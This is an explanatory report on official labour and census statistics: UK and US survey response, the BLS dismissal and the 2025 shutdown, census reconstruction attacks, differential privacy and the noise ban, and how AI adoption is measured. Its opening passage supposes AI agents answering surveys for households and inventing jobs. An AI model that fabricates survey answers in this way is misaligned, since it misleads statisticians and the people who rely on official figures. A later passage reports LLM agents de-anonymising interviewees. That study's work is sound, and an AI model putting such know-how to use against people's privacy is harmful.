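The online-first design could let AI answer the survey, because an invited household can give the link to a chatbot, which is harder to do with an interviewer on the doorstep. But ONS chooses which households to invite. For the existing survey it draws 25,800 new addresses a quarter from roughly 30 million homes, so any one home has a less than one in a thousand chance of being picked each quarter. A fraudster would need to control more than 100,000 homes to expect 100 invitations in a quarter, a barrier that opt-in panels lack because people can sign themselves up.

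The remaining risk is that genuine households will have AI fill in the form to save themselves the effort. If AI filled in 2% of the forms and always reported that the person had a job, and the true employment rate was 75%, the survey would overstate the rate by half a percentage point. Ordinary nonresponse caused a larger error in early 2024. A household also has little to gain from false answers, because it can answer only for itself.

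There seems to be no published estimate of how often this happens in the new survey. The AI section of the regulator's 2026 report covers only statistical offices' own use of the technology. One ONS tool, Survey Assist, uses AI to help sort people's answers into standard categories, which might ease the new survey's trouble with occupations. The regulator finds that most such work is still being tested.

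Unlike private pollsters, ONS can link respondents to payroll records. It could therefore check whether respondents' answers differ from their employers' reports more often online than in telephone interviews. Some mismatches have innocent explanations, and the records don't show who is out of work and looking for a job. But an AI agent that invented jobs for a whole household would often contradict the tax data.

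ONS is also studying whether to make some of its household surveys compulsory, and its executives will get the results in early 2027. Compulsion would probably bring in many people who now refuse. It would also require reluctant people to fill in a form online, and they have the most reason to let a chatbot do it.

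## The US Current Population Survey

The Current Population Survey, the American counterpart of Britain's Labour Force Survey, still gets answers from about two households in three. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which has used it for the official unemployment figures since the 1940s. Its response rate has been falling for more than a decade, but the only gap in its modern record is October 2025, when a government shutdown prevented the interviews.

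Each month interviewers try to reach about 60,000 eligible households, chosen at random. They interview each household for four months in a row, then again for four months after an eight-month break. The first interview is usually a visit, and most later ones are by telephone. Interviewers ask what work people did in one week, generally the one that includes the 12th, and whether those without work were looking for it. The federal government also uses state and local figures based partly on the answers to help decide how to distribute its money.

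Government departments can add extra questions to the survey in certain months. The Department of Agriculture did so every December to measure how many families struggle to afford food, but it stopped in 2025. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The End of the Food Security Supplement in the Current Population Survey* (2026), this essentially ended a consistent national source of data on the subject.

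### From 90% to the upper 60s

Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, find that the survey's response rate fell by 1.14 percentage points a year from 2013 until the pandemic, and by more than 2 points a year from September 2020.

| Month | Response rate |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% |
| February 2020 | 82% |
| June 2020 | 64.9% |
| September 2020 | 79% |
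| September 2025 | about 69% |
| November 2025 | 64.0% |
| February 2026 | about 66% |

The survey's response rate was 64% in November 2025, the lowest month on record, so Conversable Economist's description of a fall almost to 60% slightly overstates the decline.

The sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61%. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) report to Congress on modernising the survey. The US labour force is about 170 million, so a change of 0.1 percentage points in the unemployment rate represents 170,000 people, or about 49 respondents.

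Twenty years ago BLS could treat a monthly change of 0.18 points in the unemployment rate as statistically significant. By September 2025 the change had to be 0.21 points. The loss of respondents accounts for the whole difference. Their number has fallen from about 109,000 to 78,000, while the population aged 16 and over has grown from about 229 million to 274 million. Chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so the fall multiplies it by 1.18, and 0.18 × 1.18 is 0.21. A one-month rise from 4.3% to 4.5% would have been statistically significant then but would not be now.

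BLS's own target was that a change of 0.2 points should be significant. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3, because it expected response to keep falling, as GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) reports. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the federal government for Congress.)

The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021. The Census Bureau expected to publish an analysis of 2020 to 2024 in May 2026. The last bias study listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates*, last updated on 28 October, was still one from January 2024.

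Cai and Baker, cited by Miller and Pitts, found that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews, which would push the unemployment rate down. Bee and Rothbaum linked the survey to tax records and found that since 2020 nonresponse has made incomes look too high. The Census Bureau now publishes adjusted weights to correct this.

Johnson (2026), in *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*, cites a calculation by Brady West that bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30%. That can't be a general rule, since this survey's income figures became biased when its response rate was around 70%.

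### Why people stop answering

David Johnson, Maggie Meinhardt and John Sabelhaus give three main reasons in Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*: interviewers find it harder to reach people, people don't want to give up the time, and they worry about what will happen to their data. BLS gives similar reasons. Neither measures how much each reason contributes, but the CPS provides some clues.

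The evidence is strongest for problems with contact. Response is lowest in a household's first month and in its fifth, when interviewers return after the long break. The shutdown delayed some households' first interviews from October to November 2025. Rodgers's *A Missing Piece* shows that these households responded about as rarely as new households do, even though they were officially in their second month, when response is normally higher. So the difficulty seems to lie in the first approach, before an interviewer has got to know anyone. Households with only mobile phones are also harder to reach, according to the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2023 Modernization Efforts*.

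Interview length is a weaker explanation for the falling response rate. The Census Bureau says an interview takes ten minutes at most, and the questions have changed little over the years. A constant burden can't by itself explain the decline, though people may have less patience now that they get so many other survey requests.

Distrust is a plausible cause of falling response, but it is hard to confirm. Johnson cites polls in which 17% of Americans trust the federal government and 52% trust its statistical system. Among those who have used federal statistics, 74% trust the system, but people who trust the numbers are probably more likely to use them. Distrust of Washington can't explain why response to employment surveys was falling in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands before the pandemic. Canada's labour force survey has lost respondents too, even though it is compulsory.

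The timing of the decline doesn't fit AI scams well as a cause, though someone who has heard of cloned voices may well hang up on a stranger who asks about their job. Eight points of the fall came before the pandemic, and the faster decline began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Neither Brookings nor BLS mentions scam calls or AI among the causes. If scam calls mattered a great deal, they should lower response more in the months when interviewers telephone than in the months when they visit. Response is still higher in the telephone months, but a better test is whether the difference has narrowed since 2022, which can be checked with the rates BLS publishes by month of interview.

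### Less money and fewer people

The Census Bureau expected to spend $110 million on the survey in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2026 Field Test*. That is about $150 a month for each household in the sample and $225 for each one that answers. An interview on Verasight's panel costs about a fiftieth as much.

BLS's funding had shrunk by more than 20% since 2010 after inflation, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Erika McEntarfer, then the head of BLS, warned that the agency might have to cut 5,000 households from the monthly sample. It has not done so, but last year it collected fewer prices for the consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes.

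BLS also lost 13% of its workforce between 2024 and January 2026, and the Census Bureau lost 15%, according to Johnson. In September 2025 about a third of BLS's 36 leadership posts were empty. BLS has since been hiring, mostly at entry level, which does little to replace people who knew how the estimates work.

The decline began before the Trump administration, which sped it up. Budgets had been falling under both parties, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* also argues.

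### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025 BLS reported weak job growth for July and sharply lowered its earlier figures for May and June. President Trump fired McEntarfer the same day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report.

The job count comes from the survey of employers, and BLS always revises it. Employers covering about 60% of the survey's employment reply in time for the first estimate, rising to about 90% by the third. BLS later checks the total against unemployment-insurance records. It first estimated job growth in July 2023 at 187,000, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and 148,000. The employer survey's response rate fell from 62% to 42% between 2015 and 2025. Large revisions are a nuisance to anyone who has to make decisions based on the first figure, but they are not a sign of fraud.

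Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy, ran the agency for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as commissioner by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto joined BLS in 2015 and specialises in inflation. He was working at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him.

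There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with the figures. BLS reported job losses in several months after McEntarfer's dismissal, and hours before Matsumoto's confirmation it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to the dismissal. This is good evidence that the staff under Wiatrowski were willing to publish bad news, but it can't show how the agency would respond if a president pressured Matsumoto. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that BLS would announce it in advance.

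Two other safeguards have weakened. In February 2025 the government abolished three committees of outside experts and data users that advised BLS, and GAO found that the agency had no plan to replace their advice. The administration also wants to strip job protection from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, fears that it will treat statisticians as policy staff, although they only produce the numbers that others use.

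In September 2025, the month after the dismissal, the response rate was about 69%, roughly in line with the average of the past year. If the dismissal discouraged households from answering, the effect was not immediately visible.

### The month nobody collected

The shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and covered all of October's interviewing period. Staff could not make up the interviews later, because the survey asks about a single week and people's memory of it fades. Firms keep payroll records, so BLS could still collect October's job count. McEntarfer, by then a private citizen, explained this on social media to head off conspiracy theories, as Wiseman reports in *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*.

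The consequences for the household figures come mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*:

| Figure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Published on 20 November instead of 3 October |
| October 2025 | Never collected; BLS prints a dash |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | No estimate |
| Average for 2025 | Based on 11 months |
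| October's extra questions on education | Almost certainly never asked |
| Comparisons of the same people with October 2025 | Impossible, from either October 2024 or October 2026 |

The Atlanta Fed measures wage growth by comparing the same people's earnings twelve months apart, so the missing data for October 2025 also left a gap in October 2026. Rodgers counts eight groups of households that can never have a complete set of eight interviews, and some of them will stay in the survey until early 2027.

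The missing October 2025 survey is the first gap in the public monthly files, which go back to 1976. A shutdown had covered an entire interviewing period once before, in January 2019, but BLS had funding and the interviews went ahead. The survey needs money from two departments, since the Census Bureau belongs to Commerce and BLS to Labor. Johnson describes the opposite problem in early 2026, when Commerce had its appropriation and Labor did not.

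November's figures were less reliable than usual. The Census Bureau had sent no advance letters, twice as many households as normal were new to the survey, and interviewing ran over Thanksgiving. BLS calculates the effect on its margins of error by multiplying three factors: 1.04 for the lower response, 1.06 for a change in weighting, and 1.12 for having to compare November with September. The product is 1.23, so the unemployment rate had to move by 0.26 percentage points for the change to be significant.

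The average response rate seemed to have recovered by February 2026, but Miller and Pitts found that households differed by when they joined the survey. Those that joined before the shutdown were responding at a higher rate than the earlier trend predicted. Those that joined afterwards fell below the trend in 12 of 13 comparisons, including households that joined after the letters had resumed. The last households that joined before the shutdown will leave the sample by January 2027. If response among the newer households doesn't improve, the overall rate will drop again, even without another shutdown.

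### Web forms, gift cards and tax records

BLS and the Census Bureau are putting most of their effort into letting people answer online, as some respondents have asked to do. Online collection should cost less than sending interviewers and may reach people who won't talk to them. But, as in Britain, people may answer differently without an interviewer. Interviewers' probing matters for several of the survey's questions, according to *Cognitive Testing for an Internet Self-Response Mode of the Current Population Survey* (2025). If a web form led fewer people to mention that they had looked for work, unemployment would appear to fall.

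To catch this, BLS wants to run a second, web-based survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months. Two months of data would be enough to detect a 0.25-point difference in the unemployment rate between the two surveys. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, more than half the cost of the existing survey, but the Census Bureau gets only $4.4 million a year for modernisation. Afterwards, BLS would add the extra households to the official sample. If 40,000 eligible households joined and responded at today's rate, the smallest statistically significant monthly change in the unemployment rate would fall from 0.21 to about 0.16 points, lower than it was twenty years ago.

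GAO reports that the web option is due in 2027 and may slip. If BLS sticks to its plan, web responses can't start counting toward the official unemployment rate that year, because even a parallel survey that began in January 2027 would run until the middle of 2028. Britain's repeated postponements of its online survey suggest that the testing is worth the delay.

Paying people to respond is cheaper. The 2026 field test, planned for July to October, was designed to offer gift cards of $15 or $25 to households that answered online by a deadline. Paying $25 every month to every household that now responds would cost BLS about $12 million a year, or 11% of the survey's current cost. Fewer repeat visits might offset some of that. With 18,000 households and a budget of $2.5 million, the test is too small to measure precisely how a web form would change the estimated unemployment rate.

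Congress could make the survey compulsory, but BLS opposes this. It has found that states that require employers to answer the job survey don't get noticeably higher response rates, perhaps because the states don't enforce the rule.

Some experts GAO interviewed favor blending survey answers with tax, unemployment-insurance or private payroll data. BLS and the Census Bureau doubt that this can work for the monthly figures, because the records arrive too late and use different definitions of employment. They see more promise in using records to find out who isn't answering and to adjust the weights.

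Very little of this had reached the published numbers by late 2026. The sample is still 60,000 eligible households, and interviewers still visit or telephone them. BLS had returned to its normal release schedule by January 2026, but another brief funding lapse delayed the next jobs report from 6 to 11 February. It made its yearly update to the population totals with February's figures, a month later than usual. On 10 November the two agencies held a public webinar on the modernisation, announced in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

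### What AI tools can do for a statistical office

Sorting written answers into categories is the most proven use. BLS receives hundreds of thousands of short descriptions of workplace injuries each year and codes each one for what happened and which part of the body was hurt. Until 2014, people did all of this by hand. Alexander Measure of BLS then developed a neural network for the job, and estimated in 2017 that it made 39% fewer errors than the agency's human coders. That figure is an average over several kinds of code, and it is weaker evidence for unusual injuries, because the program has few examples of them to learn from.

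The same approach suits job descriptions, which people will have to type themselves once the survey goes online. Britain's Survey Assist is an attempt at this. A program could also ask the follow-up question an interviewer would have asked, such as what a "consultant" does. BLS would need the parallel survey to check these follow-ups too, since a badly worded automated question could shift thousands of answers in the same direction.

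Filling gaps with predicted answers is riskier. BLS left a dash in place of the October 2025 unemployment rate. A model could have estimated the rate from benefit claims, payroll records and the months on either side, and the result might have been close. But it would have included no survey answers about that October, and it could easily have missed a jump in unemployment that lasted only a few weeks.

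## The US census, privacy noise and synthetic records

Like ONS, BLS uses outside population totals to scale up its household survey. The Census Bureau produces these totals by updating the last census for births, deaths and migration. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition campaigning against the government's plans for 2030, points out that statisticians weight nearly every other US survey to census counts too. The count also decides how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Census data help to allocate about $2.8 trillion of federal spending, according to Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*.

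A hypothetical country has 100 million workers in two groups, and all of them vote. In the larger group of 60 million, 4% are unemployed and 40% support a certain candidate. In the smaller group of 40 million, 9% are unemployed and 66% support the candidate. The census counts everyone in the larger group but misses a tenth of the smaller one, so surveys give the smaller group a weight of 36/96, or 37.5%, instead of 40%. Everyone the surveys contact answers truthfully.

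| | Truth | Weighted to the faulty census |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Unemployed people | 6.0 million | 5.64 million |
| Support for the candidate | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The rate hardly changes, but the count of unemployed people falls by 360,000 and the leading candidate appears to be behind. Averaging many polls would not help, because they would all use the same faulty weights.

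### Tables that give back the records

The law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers secret, but mapmakers, councils and researchers want figures for very small places. In 2010 the bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, nearly 500 per person. Most described single census blocks, the smallest areas on the bureau's maps, and some blocks had one resident. About 57% of people were the only person on their block with their combination of age, sex, race and ethnicity.

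The bureau's main protection was swapping, which meant exchanging some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere before making the tables. It protected individual records more strictly, publishing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed that tables revealed less than individual records.

Published tables can reveal individual records even when they contain only totals. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows a man aged 30 to 34 and two women aged 65 to 69. Another breaks the same figures down by race and shows that the man and one woman are White and the other woman is Asian. Only one set of three records fits both tables, so anyone can reconstruct the records. Someone who also knew the women's names and exact ages might then work out which woman had described herself as Asian.

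The Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 tables. It treated 6.2 billion published figures as a system of equations and solved it with commercial optimisation software. For 46.48% of the reconstructed people, someone on the same block had exactly that age, sex, race and ethnicity. The bureau then looked for the reconstructed people in commercial databases that included names. It found a match on block, age and sex for 45% of them, and 38% of those matches gave the right name. It reported that it had re-identified about 17% of the population, or 52 million people. With a more accurate list of names, the figure was 179 million.

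### How much of it was chance

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the bureau had never calculated how many matches guessing would produce. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national mix of ages and sexes, then drew other combinations of age and sex at random and checked whether they appeared on those blocks. They appeared 52.6% of the time, because many people live on large blocks where almost any combination is present. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected match rate of 40.9% from guessing, not far below the bureau's 46.48%.

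In an experiment with heavier swapping, the bureau swapped half of all households, and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. This result is consistent with both sides' views. The bureau concluded that swapping doesn't protect people, while Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most of the matches had been due to chance.

Ruggles and Van Riper's case is weaker for small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, the bureau matched just over 20% of its records, while random guesses got age and sex right 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20% to the tables' five-year age groups, since a guess at exact age within the right group succeeds one time in five. But if so, the tables had already revealed everything except the exact age. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a hostile case study of the bureau's decision, also finds that simple arithmetic on a few tables can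 reconstruct most blocks.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a match with one reconstruction proves little, because a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and each attaches different identities to the records.

Abowd and colleagues, who included bureau staff, largely answered both objections. They used 34 sets of tables, grouped ages into 38 bands, and showed from published data alone that in 70% of blocks only one set of records fits the tables. Those blocks are mostly small and hold 97 million people. Muralidhar's objection still applies to the other blocks, where more than two thirds of the population lives.

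To account for chance, the team looked at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block. For example, if a block of 20 people has 12 non-Hispanic White residents and one Hispanic White resident, guessing the most common category is right for the 12 but wrong for the Hispanic White resident. In the blocks with only one solution, the team could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. The later version of the paper, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, reports accuracy from 60.3% to 95.4% for people like these. The team used both a poor commercial list of names and an accurate one built from the census itself, so the highest figure presumably requires better data than most attackers would have.

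The critics were right that chance accounted for much of the first headline match rate, but about 1% of the population was exposed in a way that chance can't explain. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that this exposure matters, because age, race and home ownership are not very sensitive and often appear in other public records. Abowd and colleagues reply that other 2010 tables could expose same-sex couples or households that break occupancy rules.

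### Differential privacy

The bureau's answer for 2020 was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a publication can reveal about any one person. The published results must be almost equally likely whether or not that person's record is in the data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

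M is the procedure that turns the data into published figures, adding random noise, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference, so the results contain no information about anyone. The rule does not stop people from learning that a block is mostly White, since that would be true without any single resident's answer.

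For a simple count, the procedure can add noise from a Laplace distribution, in which each extra person of error divides the probability by e^ε. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by one, so it makes any result at most e^ε times as likely. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If the standard deviation is 3 people, ε is 0.47, and adding or removing one person makes any result at most 1.6 times as likely.

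With that noise, the published population of a city of 100,000 will usually fall between 99,994 and 100,006, a negligible difference. The published figure for a block of 10 people will usually fall between 4 and 16, which is too imprecise to be much use to a planner deciding whether the street needs a bus stop.

Privacy losses add up. If the office publishes ten such counts that all include the same person, the total ε is 4.7, and the person's record can make a combination of results up to 110 times as likely as it would be without that record. An office that publishes hundreds of statistics that include the same person has to add a lot of noise, accept a large ε or publish less.

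The bureau kept the state totals exact, since they decide seats in Congress, and added noise to the figures for smaller places. For the tables about people that states use to draw districts, it chose an ε of 17.14, under a slightly relaxed version of differential privacy. Because e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee is very weak in the worst case. Abowd and colleagues' attack failed on the protected data, which is better evidence that the method worked, though they acknowledge that there may be undiscovered attacks.

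Users complained mostly about the data for small places. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that the error would make census data much less useful for social and health research, and cited a study by Hauer and Santos-Lozada on how it would distort Covid-19 rates.

Part of the trouble is that a census office can't publish a negative number of people. Suppose 1,000 blocks have no residents from some small ethnic group. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 makes about half of the counts negative, and if the office changes those to zero, the 1,000 blocks will together show about 1,000 people who don't exist. If the counts must also add up to a fixed total, the office has to subtract the extra people from blocks where the group does live. The 2020 census used a more elaborate system, but it also had to avoid negative counts.

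### Synthetic records

Some research needs individual records, such as a study of how earnings depend on age and education together. A statistical office can publish synthetic records instead of real ones. These describe artificial people and are generated from real confidential data, whereas simulated respondents come from a language model whose training data may not include any answers to the question.

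A statistical office usually builds each artificial person one characteristic at a time. It draws an age from the real distribution of ages, then an education level from a model of how education varies with age, then earnings from a model based on both. Sometimes it replaces only the riskiest values and leaves the rest, as the bureau did for some records in 2010. Synthetic records can still compromise privacy, because a model that fits the data too closely can reproduce the record of a real person with unusual characteristics.

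Synthetic records get the averages and relationships included in the models about right, but relationships the models leave out are weakened or lost. Suppose the office generates both earnings and commuting time from age alone. In the real data, earnings have a correlation of 0.3 with both commuting time and age, and commuting time has a correlation of 0.2 with age. In the synthetic file, age is the only link between earnings and commuting time, so if the relationships are linear, their correlation falls to 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. A researcher would wrongly conclude that people with long commutes earn hardly any more than others, and could not detect the error from the file. A relationship that holds only in one region or ethnic group is also weakened or lost when the office fits a single model to the whole country.

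Synthetic records are useful for drafting an analysis, but a surprising result needs to be checked against the real data. The researcher writes and tests the analysis on the synthetic file, then sends the program to the statistical office, which runs it on the confidential records and releases the results after a privacy review. The Census Bureau did this for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a file that combined survey answers with earnings and benefit records. The check takes staff time, and every result the office releases reveals a little more about the real records.

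### What language models add to the risk

The bureau's reconstruction used no AI. Language models have helped most with re-identifying people from text. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, 24 mentioned published work. AI agents with web search found the publication for 6 of these. Some of the six were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

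Li confirmed the matches by comparing the interviews with the publications, and rejected a seventh that the model had rated equally certain. Six out of 125 is about 5%, but the scientists had been asked to describe a recent project in detail, which made their interviews easier to trace than most. Li expects the number to grow as more of the interviewees' work is published. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details as a courtesy, not as a safeguard.

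A census record has only a few categories and no written answers, so this result is weak evidence about census tables. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) lists AI among the things that make it easier to identify people from published data. An AI agent could plausibly do the tedious work of comparing records with lists of names, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much this would add to the risk for census tables. The risk is clearer for surveys with open questions, because written answers could identify real people. Panel firms value those answers partly because they help to expose AI respondents.

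### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all new statistics that the Census Bureau publishes. The order allows two methods: coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges), which is preferred, and suppression (withholding figures), which is a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers the main methods of the last four censuses. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen compare the result to the standards of 1980.

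Coarsening has the advantage that a range such as "between 5 and 9 people" is true, while a noisy count of 12 looks exact and may be wrong. It isn't generally more accurate, though, and accuracy is the order's stated aim. Rounding to the nearest 10 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9 people, almost the same as the noise in the earlier example. If 1,000 blocks each have three residents from a small group, rounding turns every count into zero, so the total is also zero. With noise, and with negative counts left in, the total would be 3,000, give or take about 95. The office could publish the group's total for the city, but not for every area that someone might want to draw.

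Coarsening also has to be severe to protect people. Abowd and colleagues found that suppression and heavier swapping either failed to stop their attack or made the data unfit for redistricting. Several of them had built the 2020 system and so had a stake in this conclusion, but they published their workflow for others to test. The Association of Public Data Users reports that even critics of the 2020 method are deeply worried about the ban.

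Small places will probably lose the most. The bureau has used noise since the 1970s to publish more data about them (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026). Bureau leaders discussed the order at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August, and accounts of what they said differ. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss After Controversial Rule Change*, which draws on attendees' notes, reports that the bureau would stop publishing entire datasets. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that it is discontinuing no data products. Both could be right if the products survive with fewer tables. The bureau says the allowed methods can reduce the amount and detail of what it publishes.

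The American Community Survey, which many pollsters use to weight their samples by age and education, is already affected. The Association of Public Data Users says its one-year data are delayed indefinitely, and the bureau doesn't expect the survey to comply fully with the order until 2029. If the delay lasts, pollsters will have to weight to older figures.

### Who counts in 2030

In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau proposed on 10 September to change whom it counts. In 2020 it counted foreign citizens living in the United States where they usually slept, whatever their legal status, and left out only visitors. The new rule would exclude noncitizens without a green card from the count that allocates House seats. This group includes people in the country illegally, international students, workers on visas and refugees.

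The rule would also define a person's home as the place where they lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, with tax records as supporting evidence. According to Hands Off Our Census, this would count students, recent movers and retirees who winter in the south in the wrong place.

The proposal relies on a 1992 Supreme Court case, *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, in which the court wrote that usual residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The court let the bureau add federal employees who were abroad, which is a different question from whether the bureau may leave out people who live in the country. Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*, notes that some Republicans expect the restrictions to help their party when states redraw districts.

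If the narrower count were also used in the population totals that weight surveys, the Current Population Survey would still interview foreign workers but the totals would leave them out. Employment would then appear to fall although nobody had lost a job.

The rule would also ban questions about race and ethnicity, which every census since 1790 has asked in some form. Other surveys could still ask about race, but pollsters and statisticians would have no new full count by race to use in weighting the answers. They could use the 2020 census shares, which become more outdated every year, or estimates from a sample survey, which have their own errors.

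The public sent nearly 150,000 comments by 2 November, most of them opposed to the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). In the House of Representatives, 153 Democrats wrote against the rule and 45 Republicans wrote in favour. The rule was still a proposal in early December. The Florida Attorney General's Office has petitioned the bureau to go further and stop using any statistical methods in the census.

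The bureau also planned a 2026 field test to try out new systems and find problems in time to fix them, according to The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on 2026 Census Test* (2025), but it doesn't seem to have published any results. It must submit the census topics to Congress by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. In mid-2027, it plans to show users a sample of data protected by the new methods. So it has to decide whether to ask about race before anyone outside the bureau can see how well it could protect the answers.

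## Official measures of AI's spread and economic effect

The Census Bureau also produces the main official figure for the share of American businesses that use AI, through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The figure was 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The survey's first AI figure, in September 2023, was 3.7%, but the two aren't comparable because the bureau has since changed the question twice.

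### One question, three wordings

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses in six groups of about 200,000 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). A different group gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business answers every 12 weeks for a year. Results come out within a few weeks. The bureau's larger Annual Business Survey is much slower. Its 2023 edition asked about AI use between 2020 and 2022, and the bureau released the answers in autumn 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared (Goldschlag, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

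Only 10% to 15% of the businesses respond, but that still gives about 20,000 answers every two weeks, enough to keep chance error on a figure of 25% to about 0.6 percentage points either way. Nonresponse bias is a bigger worry. If businesses that use AI are a quarter more likely to respond than the others, a measured rate of 25% corresponds to a true rate of 21%. Weighting by size or industry might not correct this.

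Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the measured rate jumped from 10% to 17%. A little of the jump was probably real growth, because the 2025 government shutdown left a gap of about two months between the old series and the new one. At the previous year's pace, adoption would have risen by about two thirds of a point in that time.

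The two series can't easily be joined, because the size of the jump between them varies by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the rate went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing. Multiplying the old manufacturing figure by the national ratio of 1.7 would give 8%, a third too low.

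Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change because much American work happens in the back office. Ramp sells expense-management software and publishes its own AI index. The article also mentions a Census economist who opposed the change because the bureau would no longer be able to track adoption from 2023 onwards. Both arguments have merit. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which adoption among the largest companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. By November the bureau had dropped the old question, so nobody can tell whether the fall was real.

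On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, a change unrelated to measurement. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the businesses had last seen the question twelve weeks earlier, with the old term. AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write its adverts could reasonably answer no.

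So far the effect on the headline rate looks small. A table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so 24.2% is about 0.7 points below trend, a gap that chance could explain.

The share of businesses that don't know whether they use AI may have changed more. It was 10% to 11% at the end of 2025. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts it at 13.9% after the renaming, but notes that nobody has established a link. If a quarter of businesses say yes and 13.9% don't know, the true rate of AI use among respondents could be from 25% to 39%.

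The bureau could have measured the effect by giving a random half of one group the old wording and the other half the new one. With 10,000 answers in each half, any effect larger than about 1.2 points would have shown up. It doesn't seem to have published such a test for either change. Other agencies might also use different words from the Census Bureau, since Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still say AI.

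### Why other surveys give higher rates

Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. The figures describe different things, which helps explain the gap. The figures in the table below all date from around the end of 2025.

| Source | Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | 18% | businesses | AI in any business function, last two weeks |
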